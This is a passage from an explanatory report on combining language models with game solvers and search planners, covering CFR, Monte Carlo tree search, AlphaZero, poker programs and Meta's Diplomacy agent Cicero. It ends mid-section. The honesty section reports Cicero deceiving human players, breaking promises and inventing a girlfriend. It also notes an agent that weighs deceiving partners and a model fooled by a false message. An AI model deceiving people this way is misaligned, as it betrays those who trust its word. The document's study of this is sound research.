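# Combining language models with game-theoretic solvers and search planners

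## What game solvers, search planners and language models each do

Almost all the computer programs that have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker used a *game solver*, a *search planner* or both. A game solver computes a strategy for a fully specified game, usually a strategy close to an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A search planner simulates possible continuations from the current position and picks the move that turns out best. Both need to be given the rules, the legal moves and the payoffs before they can start.

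Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read an account of an unfamiliar situation, talk with the people in it and write code, but they have planned less well than specialised solvers and planners. In a *hybrid*, a language model and a solver or planner both help choose what to do or say. Researchers disagree about whether general AI is likely to reach superhuman strategic play through hybrids.

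### Games as trees

Game theorists describe a game with several moves in *extensive form*, as a tree that branches at every decision. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, the 2007 paper behind most later poker programs, give the standard definition. An extensive-form game consists of:

- a finite set of players;
- a set of histories, each of them a sequence of actions from the start of the game, some of which end it;
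- for every history that does not end the game, the legal actions and the player who moves next;
- fixed probabilities for the moves that chance makes, such as a deal of cards;
- a payoff to each player at every ending;
- for each player, a division of their decision points into information sets.

An *information set* is all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. The player therefore has to act the same way in all of them. In chess, every information set holds a single position. Rock-paper-scissors can be represented as a tree in which the first player writes down a choice and keeps it face down while the second player chooses. The first player's choice leads to one of three positions, and all three lie in one information set for the second player. A game with an information set that holds more than one position is an *imperfect-information game*.

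Kuhn poker, the usual teaching example, is slightly more complex. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3, then take turns to pass or bet one more chip (Neller and Lanctot, 2013, *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*). A player may hold any of three cards at any of four points in the betting, so the game has 12 information sets. Each contains two positions, because the opponent may hold either of the other cards. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a casino game, has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets.

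In game theory, a strategy gives a probability for every legal action at every information set. The probabilities matter because opponents can exploit a predictable player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always throws rock will lose to an opponent who notices and throws paper.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most on average against the other players' strategies. When every player's strategy is a best response to all the others, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium is for both players to throw each shape with probability 1/3. Every reply to that mix averages zero, so neither player can gain by changing.

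*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this, as the average amount it loses to an opponent who responds to it perfectly. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1. If a player throws rock 40% of the time and the other two shapes 30% each, the best response is to always throw paper, which wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an exploitability of 0.1. The equilibrium mix has an exploitability of zero.

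It is a worst-case measure, which is easy to forget when reading poker results. The equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. In poker, the equilibrium strategy does make money, because opponents can make many mistakes that lose them chips.

### Regret matching and CFR

For poker, the most successful way to find an equilibrium has been to let a program play itself and keep a record of what it should have done. The basic rule is *regret matching*, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Neller and Lanctot explain it with two players who stake a dollar each on rock-paper-scissors. Say the first player throws rock into the opponent's paper and loses the dollar, a payoff of −1. Paper would have drawn, for 0, and scissors would have won, for +1. The regret for an action is what it would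 have earned minus what the actual choice earned:

- rock: −1 − (−1) = 0
- paper: 0 − (−1) = 1
- scissors: 1 − (−1) = 2

Regret matching chooses the next action with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets, so the player now throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Regrets add up over time. If the player throws scissors in the next round and the opponent throws rock, the new regrets are 1, 2 and 0, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

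A live opponent who knew the rule could do the same calculations and exploit each shift in strategy as it appeared. The method is therefore suited to simulation, where a program applies it to both sides over a very large number of rounds. The strategy keeps fluctuating from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game (one in which one side's gain is the other's loss), the two sides' average strategies over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium. According to Neller and Lanctot, the point people most often misunderstand is that the solution is this average, not the last strategy the program reaches.

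*Counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR, applies regret matching separately at every information set in the tree. If R<sup>+</sup>(I, a) is the total regret so far for not taking action a at information set I, with negative totals set to zero, the next strategy there is

$$\sigma(I,a)=\frac{R^{+}(I,a)}{\sum_{b}R^{+}(I,b)}$$

or an even split when every total is zero. One adjustment makes this work in a tree. CFR weights each regret by the probability that chance and the other players would bring play to that information set, and leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had been steering for that spot. Hence "counterfactual". Without the adjustment the program would learn nothing about situations that its current strategy happens to avoid.

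Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the second player holds the 2 and faces a bet at the very start, when both sides still act at random. Passing loses the one chip the player has already put in the pot. Calling wins two chips if the opponent has the 1 and loses two if the opponent has the 3, so it averages zero. The current half-and-half strategy is worth −0.5, which leaves a regret of +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for passing. Two of the six possible deals lead here, and the opponent bets half the time, so the weight is 1/6 and the program records +1/12 and −1/12. On the next iteration it will always call. This becomes a mistake once the simulated opponent has learned to bet mostly with the 3. Regret for passing then builds up, and the strategy shifts back toward passing.

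Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so a program can limit the total by reducing each one separately. If both players' average regret is below some small number ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium. The bound on average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

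One test of the method used a simplified version of limit hold'em with 1.65 trillion positions. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the strategy's exploitability was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who folds every hand. That figure applies only to the simplified game, which groups similar hands and plays them all the same way. An opponent in the full game who can tell those hands apart might find more to exploit.

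### Monte Carlo tree search

Search planners were first developed for chess. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, describes the design used from the 1950s onward, in which a search function looks ahead and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. The usual search was *minimax*, which tries every move as deep as time permits and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. IBM's Deep Blue used this design to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The design worked poorly for Go, which has far more moves per turn than chess and no reliable formula for scoring a position.

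*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which dates from 2006, samples continuations and makes no attempt to try them all. It grows a tree from the current position by repeating four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the planner moves down the tree, choosing one move at each position, until it reaches a position with moves it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion. It adds one of those moves to the tree.
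3. Simulation. It plays the game out from there, in the simplest version with random moves.
4. Backpropagation. It adds the result to the record of every position on the path back to the root.

Selection is where the skill lies, since the planner has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly examined. The most common rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move j with the highest value of

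$$\bar{X}_j + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where X̄<sub>j</sub> is the average result of the simulations through that move, n is the number of visits to the current position, n<sub>j</sub> is the number of visits to the move, and c sets the appetite for exploring. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used c = 0.7 and found that the exact value made little difference in their games.

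Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has had 80 of them and averages 0.60, while move B has had 20 and averages 0.50. A scores 0.60 + 0.17 = 0.77 and B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the planner tries B even though its average is lower. If B keeps averaging 0.50, it gets twelve more visits before A has the higher score again. When time runs out, the planner plays the move with the most visits or the best average. In a game without hidden information, UCT chooses the same move as a full minimax search if it has enough time.

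MCTS made Go programs much stronger, but they were still weaker than the champions. DeepMind's AlphaGo closed the gap by adding neural networks and beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, is the clearest example of this approach. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The probabilities guide which moves the search explores, and the estimate replaces the random playout. The program trains by playing itself. After each game, it adjusts the network's predictions toward the moves the search favored and the actual result, which improves the next search.

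AlphaZero learned each game starting from only the rules. In 100-game matches, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network made up for the lower speed by guiding the search towards more promising moves. Its generality was limited, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and people wrote each game's rules into the program.

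### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

A planner of this kind needs the positions at the edge of its search to have definite values, which they have in chess but not in poker. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* shows why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player's choice is hidden from the second. If the first player searches one move ahead and assumes the second player will reply with the equilibrium mix, rock, paper and scissors all score zero, so always throwing rock looks as good as anything else. But an opponent who noticed would switch to always throwing paper, and rock would be worth −1. The value of the position after rock therefore depends on how often the first player throws rock, which an ordinary search does not account for.

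In poker, if a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else can fold whenever that player bets. To bet well with a strong hand, a program therefore has to work out what it would have done with all the weak hands it might have held, and bluff with some of them.

A popular shortcut is *determinization*. The planner randomly deals the hidden cards in a way that fits what it has seen, searches the resulting open game, and combines the answers from many such deals. This has produced expert-level bridge, but Cowling and colleagues describe two faults. The first, *strategy fusion*, appears in a choice between a guaranteed 0.5 and a bet on a hidden coin that scores 1 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one. The bet is worth 0 on average, but the planner can see the coin in every sampled world, so it always calls correctly there, values the bet at 1 and turns down the guaranteed 0.5.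 The second fault, *non-locality*, is that some of the sampled worlds are nearly impossible, because an opponent holding those cards would have played differently earlier. Since the planner sees every card in the sampled worlds, it also places no value on moves that only gain or conceal information.

*Information-set MCTS*, which Cowling and colleagues introduced, builds one tree whose nodes are information sets. Each pass still deals the hidden cards at random and uses only moves legal under that deal, but all the passes add their results to the same nodes. In the coin example, the planner now has a single node for "call the coin", where the good and bad outcomes average to zero, so it takes the sure 0.5. The new planner beat determinization in a board game with hidden pieces and in a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's marks. In the Chinese card game Dou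 Di Zhu, the two performed about equally well.

Information-set MCTS finds a decent strategy quickly but often misses the equilibrium. The versions that Cowling and colleagues tested also treated every possible deal as equally likely, whatever the opponent had done. They thought this was acceptable in their three games but noted that strong poker play depends on better guesses about the opponent's cards.

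The best poker programs ran CFR during play as well as before it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) built Libratus around a coarse *blueprint* strategy for the whole game, which the program refined in real time for the part of the game it had reached. The refined strategy had to leave the opponent no more than slightly better off than the blueprint did, whatever cards the opponent held. Their later program Pluribus looked only a limited distance ahead and let each player in the search choose among four ways of playing out the rest of the hand, so that opponents in the search could exploit an unbalanced strategy.

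### What the methods need, and what they guarantee

CFR and MCTS need much the same inputs. For any history, a program has to return whose turn it is, which moves are legal and what each move leads to. The list of moves has to be finite, and in practice short. Every ending needs a numerical payoff. If the game has hidden information, the program also has to track what each player has seen.

Even in poker, where the rules are settled, meeting these demands takes work. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, mostly because players may bet any whole number of dollars. Libratus and Pluribus used *abstraction*, which means they grouped similar hands and considered only a few bet sizes (between 1 and 14 at any one decision, for Pluribus). Someone has to decide which hands count as similar. Business negotiations lack even a predefined list of possible offers.

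The guarantee a game solver provides depends heavily on the kind of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that neither side has a built-in advantage or that the players alternate seats. The player needs no knowledge of the opponent for this to hold. It also doesn't matter if the two players have computed different equilibria, because one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other's from another also form an equilibrium.

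This guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player computes an equilibrium independently and takes their own place in it, the players almost never end up evenly spaced.

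The same problem can arise with only two players in a *mixed-motive game*, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In an example from Neller and Lanctot, Monica wants to see a film and Gary wants to watch football. If they go to the film together, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1. If they go to the football together, Monica gets 1 and Gary gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. Both joint outings are equilibria, so if Monica's solver returns the film and Gary's returns the football, each answer is correct, but the couple end up apart and get nothing. If they let a coin toss that both can see decide where they go, each gets 1.5 on average. Most couples would talk about where to go, but a solver given only the payoff table cannot.

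In these games, as in any finite game, CFR's average regret still goes to zero, so over the long run it does as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. But it isn't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium might not be worth playing even if it did.

Two poker results give some evidence of how much the missing guarantee matters in practice. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in the two-player game, where the guarantee applies. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), where the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game. In 2019, Pluribus played professionals at six-player tables, where the guarantee doesn't apply. It won 4.8 bb/100 as the only program among five humans, with a standard error of 2.5, and 3.2 bb/100 when five copies of it faced one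 human, with a standard error of 1.5. Those margins are about two standard errors from zero, which is good evidence that Pluribus was winning but weak evidence of how much. Computing its blueprint took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

So self-play with search can work well without a theoretical guarantee, at least in a game like poker, where players have little scope to cooperate and the rules forbid them to try. However, humans later learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may be because the programs' training methods, unlike CFR, were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

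### What a language model adds

Unlike the programs above, language models can try to explain a bluff, read the rules of a new game or agree to split a pot. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the experiments and finds mixed results. Models of the GPT-4 generation often missed the best action in games with two choices per player, including Monica and Gary's. Yet language models deceived, built trust and took the lead in Werewolf and Avalon, which are party games based on conversation, and they bargained with some skill. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the text, because when a situation is described at length, a model can sometimes infer from the words instead of calculating. The results on two-choice games come from models from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

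A language model can join a planner at several points, and much of the disagreement about hybrids is over which to use. It can turn a plain-language description into a formal game before planning begins. Sun and colleagues describe systems that translate descriptions into a game description language for an outside solver, and one that identifies the information sets before building the whole game tree. A language model can also put the planner's decision into words. In one bargaining system, a separate module sets the price of each offer, and the language model does only the haggling.

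A language model can also be used within the search. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, review systems in which a language model proposes the next steps to try, scores partial results, or predicts the state an action will lead to. In AlphaZero, a neural network did the first two jobs and the rules of the game supplied the third. The search results can then be used to train the model to propose better steps without searching. Most of this work concerns mathematics and programming, where the "moves" are steps of reasoning. In those fields, Wei and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40% over a single answer produced without search, and they link the gains to having a reliable check on the final result, such as a unit test. Board games have such a check because the rules determine who won, but it is much less clear what would serve as one in a conversation.

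There are five main views on how the pieces should fit together, or whether they need to:

- A planner should decide and a language model should speak, as in Cicero, Meta's 2022 program for the negotiation game Diplomacy.
- A general model should stay in charge and call a solver as a tool when a problem needs one.
- A general model should write the game as code, a *code world model*, for a planner to search.
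- General models will learn to plan well enough that a separate solver becomes unnecessary.
- Stating the game correctly is the hard part, so better solving will not carry AI far beyond games whose rules people have already written down.

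## The view that a planner should decide and a language model should speak

Meta's program Cicero is the main evidence for having a planner compute the strategy and a language model only put it into words. In 2022 it played the board game Diplomacy against people in an online league, negotiating in ordinary English, and averaged more than twice its opponents' score. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked.

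Diplomacy has seven players, each running a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are *supply centers*, and a player who holds 18 centers wins outright. Every turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then all reveal their orders at once. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player rarely gets far unless another player's unit supports the attack. Promises are not binding. Unlike chess or poker, Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game in which talk matters a great deal.

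One reason to let a planner decide is that a language model trained on records of human games learns to write what players usually write and to predict what they usually do, including their mistakes. Such a model can also be easy to fool. In the 2022 supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a model trained to imitate human moves gave a 94% probability to England sending an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% probability to England sending the army to Belgium. The researchers explain that in human games such thanks nearly always follow a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as a sign of one. A planner that works out what each move is worth to England has a basis for rejecting Russia's suggestion.

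The division also makes the language model's task easier. The planner chooses moves that are legal and wise, so the language model doesn't have to. The model that wrote Cicero's messages had 2.7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2022.

### One turn of Cicero

1. **Predict.** A model trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and estimates what each player will do. (This model is itself a fine-tuned language model, so the division is a little less strict than it sounds.) Cicero keeps the 35 most plausible sets of orders for each player.
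2. **Plan.** Conversations are private, so Cicero considers each opponent separately and runs 256 rounds of planning for the pair, using only what the two of them have said to each other. It then combines the six predictions, allowing for deals that the others may have struck out of its sight, and picks the orders that do best against them.
3. **Fix an intent.** An *intent* is the set of orders that Cicero means to give this turn, plus the orders it wants from the person it is writing to. For the other person's part, it considers only orders that they might plausibly give and that a human might plausibly propose, and takes the one worth most to itself. An imitation model fills in likely moves for the next turn.
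4. **Write.** The dialogue model receives the intent along with the board and the conversation. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's help, the message might ask for that help.
5. **Filter.** Several checks throw out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give too much away.
6. **Plan again.** Cicero recomputes its intents each time it sends or receives a message. At the deadline it plays the orders it intended most recently.

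Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the last step with a game in which Cicero plays France and is fighting England, though both would do better to stop. Cicero offers a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an English withdrawal with 85% probability and pulls back its own fleet and armies. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England accepts but also asks France to leave two valuable regions, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

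Meta had 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games for training the dialogue model to follow an intent, but players do not record what they intend. Their final orders are an unreliable substitute, because people lie and change their minds. Meta therefore trained another model to predict what two players would do if their conversation stopped right after a given message. It left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, based on how likely they were to draw a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". It also inserted a made-up exchange in which both players confirm their orders. On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the predicted orders matched the content 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler version. Meta then used the predictions as intents to train the dialogue model.

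Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53% of the messages the dialogue model wrote in the league. Another filter dropped a message if it estimated that the message would make Cicero's intended orders noticeably harder for the recipient to predict from the conversation. Honest intents could lead Cicero to tell a neighbour about an attack it was planning on them, so Cicero also used a *value filter*. When the stakes were high enough, it drafted eight messages, estimated how the recipient would respond to each, and discarded the three that left Cicero worst off.

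### The planning rule

The planning in step 2 uses a method called piKL. Each player i is assumed to choose a policy π<sub>i</sub>, a probability for each possible set of orders, that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected score, given the other players' policies π<sub>−i</sub>. The *anchor policy* τ<sub>i</sub> is the imitation model's estimate of what a human would do in that position after that conversation. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the anchor and equals zero when they match. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best policy is

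$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where Q<sub>i</sub>(a) is the expected score from action a. Since each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the results, much as CFR does.

Suppose England has told France that it will withdraw, and the anchor policy gives an 80% probability to withdrawing and 20% to attacking. Withdrawing would earn England an expected score of 0.15 (15% of the points in the game), and attacking would earn 0.20.

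- With λ = 0.1, the gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of an attack by e<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.65. The prediction becomes 29% attack and 71% withdraw.
- With λ = 0.01, the same gap multiplies the odds by e<sup>5</sup>, or 148. The prediction becomes 97% attack and 3% withdraw.

At the higher λ, the planner mostly predicts that England will keep its word, while at the lower λ it predicts whatever move benefits England most. Cicero cannot tell which kind of player it faces, so in each round of planning it draws λ at random from six values whose basic range is 0.001 to 0.3. It estimates what people usually do after such a conversation and whether this player would gain by doing something else, so it never needs to classify a message as honest or deceptive.

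For its own orders, Cicero uses λ = 0.003 and picks the action with the highest u + λ log τ. If Cicero were playing England in the example, the human preference for withdrawing would add only 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.004, to the value of that move. Attacking is worth 0.05 more, so Cicero would attack.

Earlier work on the version of Diplomacy without dialogue suggests that compromising between imitation and search sacrifices little accuracy or strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the paper that introduced piKL, tested predictions on 226 human games. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. With λ = 0.001, it was at least as strong as search with no anchor and still much closer to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and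 Planning* (2022) points out that imitation models often play worse than the people they copy, which makes imitation alone a weak basis for play.

### Why self-play is not enough

AlphaZero needed no human games, but Cicero did because Diplomacy involves allies. The equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover games with allies, where a program that trains only with copies of itself may settle on an equilibrium unfamiliar to human players. Meta's researchers had already seen this with a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people because it did not play as potential allies expected.

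Language makes the problem worse. Two copies of a program could come to use any string of letters to mean "support me into Bulgaria", which would work between them but fail with a human player. Earlier bargaining programs trained by self-play succeeded at their tasks in a language that people could not interpret. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that more computing cannot fix this, because nothing in self-play leads the program toward human conventions.

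Cicero therefore used self-play only with the human anchor, to learn how much each position is worth and to improve a model of moves that doesn't take dialogue as input. Simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the anchor predicted the moves of all seven players together, so it reflected the deals that people tend to make in private without reproducing the conversations. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0%, compared with 25.8% when it learned position values only from human games.

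### The human league

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The site had told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players that these games included a program. The format was "blitz", with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Unless someone won outright, each game stopped at a fixed date and the players shared the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each held. An even share among the seven players would be 14.3%.

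Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. The top-ranked player of those 19 averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament that had 21 participants and was part of the league.

Cicero's play was strong but not yet superhuman, and the paper's title calls it "human-level." Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of short turns is one reason Cicero's occasional odd messages did not reveal it as an AI, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder.

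### What the intents and filters added

Two expert players, both co-authors, rated messages written for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the dialogue model had written them. The ratings were made before any filtering:

| What the dialogue model was given | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
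| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Showing the model the board produced most of the gain in consistency with the board, while giving it the intent contributed more to consistency with the plan.

The filters had more mixed results. The nonsense classifiers caught 83% of bad messages in a test of 362. In a test set with only 20 contradictions, the contradiction filter caught 65% of them but also removed 24% of the acceptable messages. In 62% of the cases where experts preferred one message to another, they chose the one the value filter had kept.

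None of this shows that better messages won more points. Meta tried to test that in simulation, but against six imitation agents, Cicero's score rose from 32.0% to 35.5% without intents (a run that also switched off every filter) and to 35.8% when only the nonsense filters were off. According to the supplement, this happened because fewer filters meant more messages. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be friendly, so they rewarded frequent messages regardless of content. A setting that made Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents and filters made no detectable difference. Meta's researchers concluded that these simulations were a poor way to test dialogue, which seems right, but the effect of intents on results against humans remains unmeasured.

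The evidence for the planner is much stronger. A single imitation agent playing against six copies of Cicero scored 4.5%, less than a third of an even share.

### Strategy or communication?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue that Cicero won through strategy and was not especially good at Diplomacy's social side. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. Messages about moves did best, adding 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

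I would not read too much into that result, since Cicero relies heavily on its own calculations and is a hard audience to persuade.

The games against people are more informative. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 of them, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it and the humans were equally skilled. Its advantage also varied a lot by country. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centers and Cicero with 7.9, while for Italy the averages were 3.9 and 4.1.

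To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, then compared these with their final orders. They counted a player as persuaded if the player made a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People and Cicero both made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, and Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time.

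Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew that one of their opponents was a program, and by the end of a game they were fairly good at identifying it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect distrust of machines rather than the quality of the messages. People also marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5% of the total, compared with about 2% of their messages to each other.

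Meta's league data suggest that talking helped somewhat. The supplement reports how often Cicero and another player coordinated a supported move. The orders Cicero planned before each turn's talks would have produced 2.1 such moves per game, and the orders it actually gave produced 2.6. Human players averaged 3.5. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which Cicero would play people while sending only messages about moves. If it won as often as it did with full conversation, the case that its wins came from strategy would be much stronger.

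Even then, the result would be evidence against Cicero's language, not against having a planner. Part of the weakness probably comes from its small, old dialogue model, which current models far surpass. Another part comes from the design, because Cicero's planner evaluated a message only by its effect on the current turn's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how messages affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A better language model would not fix this, because the planner would still give it no information about long-term trust.

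### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts in *AI Deception* and disagreed. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal other than the truth, which avoids the question of whether a program has beliefs of its own.

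In the paper's main example, Cicero was playing France. It agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In other games it broke agreements not to attack. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Peter Park, who co-wrote the paper, later told Courthouse News that Cicero had been "systematically deceiving" people.

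Meta defends Cicero by pointing to its design. Cicero based each message on the orders it planned to play that turn, even though this could warn a player it was about to attack. A filter removed many messages that contradicted those orders, but the researchers admitted that some got through. Because Cicero replanned after every message, it could also promise a move it planned to make and then change the plan.

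That last point explains some of the betrayals but, as Park and colleagues note, not the one in the North Sea, where the plan with Germany came before the promise to England. The design allows such cases because an intent lists orders, and a promise to defend England *if* someone invades need not contradict any order for the current turn. Cicero's statements about later turns drew on the imitation model, not the planner. Its remark about a girlfriend probably came from imitation too. The supplement reports that the dialogue model tended to invent details about its personal life, because human players often chat about theirs, and that Meta blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

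Cicero also gave little weight to keeping its promises when it chose its orders. If the imitation model predicts that a person who made a certain promise is 99 times as likely to keep it as to break it, the value of keeping it rises by λ × ln 99. With λ = 0.003, that is about 1.4 percentage points of the final score, so Cicero would break the promise for any larger gain.

Still, transcripts of striking cases cannot show how often this happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made, and flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. When experts checked a sample of the flagged messages, only about half were broken commitments, and the software could not detect false offers of alliance. So Cicero probably broke specific promises less often than people did, but "largely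 honest" is still too generous for some of what it said. The people in those games nonetheless suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of each other's.

An explicit intent makes such disputes easier to settle. For any message, someone with access to Cicero's records can compare the words, the orders it intended at that moment and the orders it finally gave. If the words don't match the intent, the language model made the error. If they match but the final orders differ, the plan changed later. With human players, researchers have to ask what they were planning and trust the answer. The check is limited because an intent doesn't include the motive for a move, and the other players never see it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive, which could help the person receiving an offer.

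### Later Diplomacy agents

Researchers have since divided the work in several other ways, and most of the later agents in this report have no separate planner during play. *Richelieu* (2024) uses a single language-model agent for planning, negotiation and memory, and the agent improves through self-play, without human game data. Before negotiating, it considers whether to deceive the other player. *Richelieu* reports beating Cicero, which counts against the view that strategy needs its own module.

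*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. After each round of talks, the model writes a summary of what it has agreed, which moves it intends to make and whether it means to keep its word. It then sees this summary when it chooses its orders. The summary resembles Cicero's intent, but the model writes it for itself, and no planner has checked whether the moves are good. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also follows Cicero in showing its negotiator the board and the recent conversation, but its prompt contains no planned orders and only tells the model to negotiate for moves that will help its position.

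At the other extreme, *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) replaces free conversation with a fixed protocol of binding contracts, through which agents negotiate joint plans. This removes most of the difficulty of interpreting a promise and much of what makes Diplomacy hard.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, used a planner to train a language model that then plays without search. They had an older program generate positions, used piKL to estimate the value of the possible orders, and fine-tuned the model to favor the better ones. A player may have up to 34 units with about 26 options each, so the model chooses orders one unit at a time, considering those it has already chosen. Xu and colleagues report that the model outperformed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data, although they had to estimate the amount of Cicero's data from its use of computer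 chips. Cicero also played without search in their main comparison, but with search in a further one. None of these games included dialogue, so they show that a language model can learn much of what a planner computes, but not that it can use what it learned to negotiate.

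## The view that a general model should call a solver as a tool

Cicero's designers decided in advance when its planner would run and what problem it would solve. In a looser arrangement, a general language model calls a solver as a tool when it needs one. The argument for this is that a solver can compute things a language model cannot work out in prose, such as an equilibrium for limit hold'em, while the language model can do what a poker solver cannot, such as explain the answer or turn to another task. The model could also use one solver for poker and another for an auction, and neither when the problem is easy.

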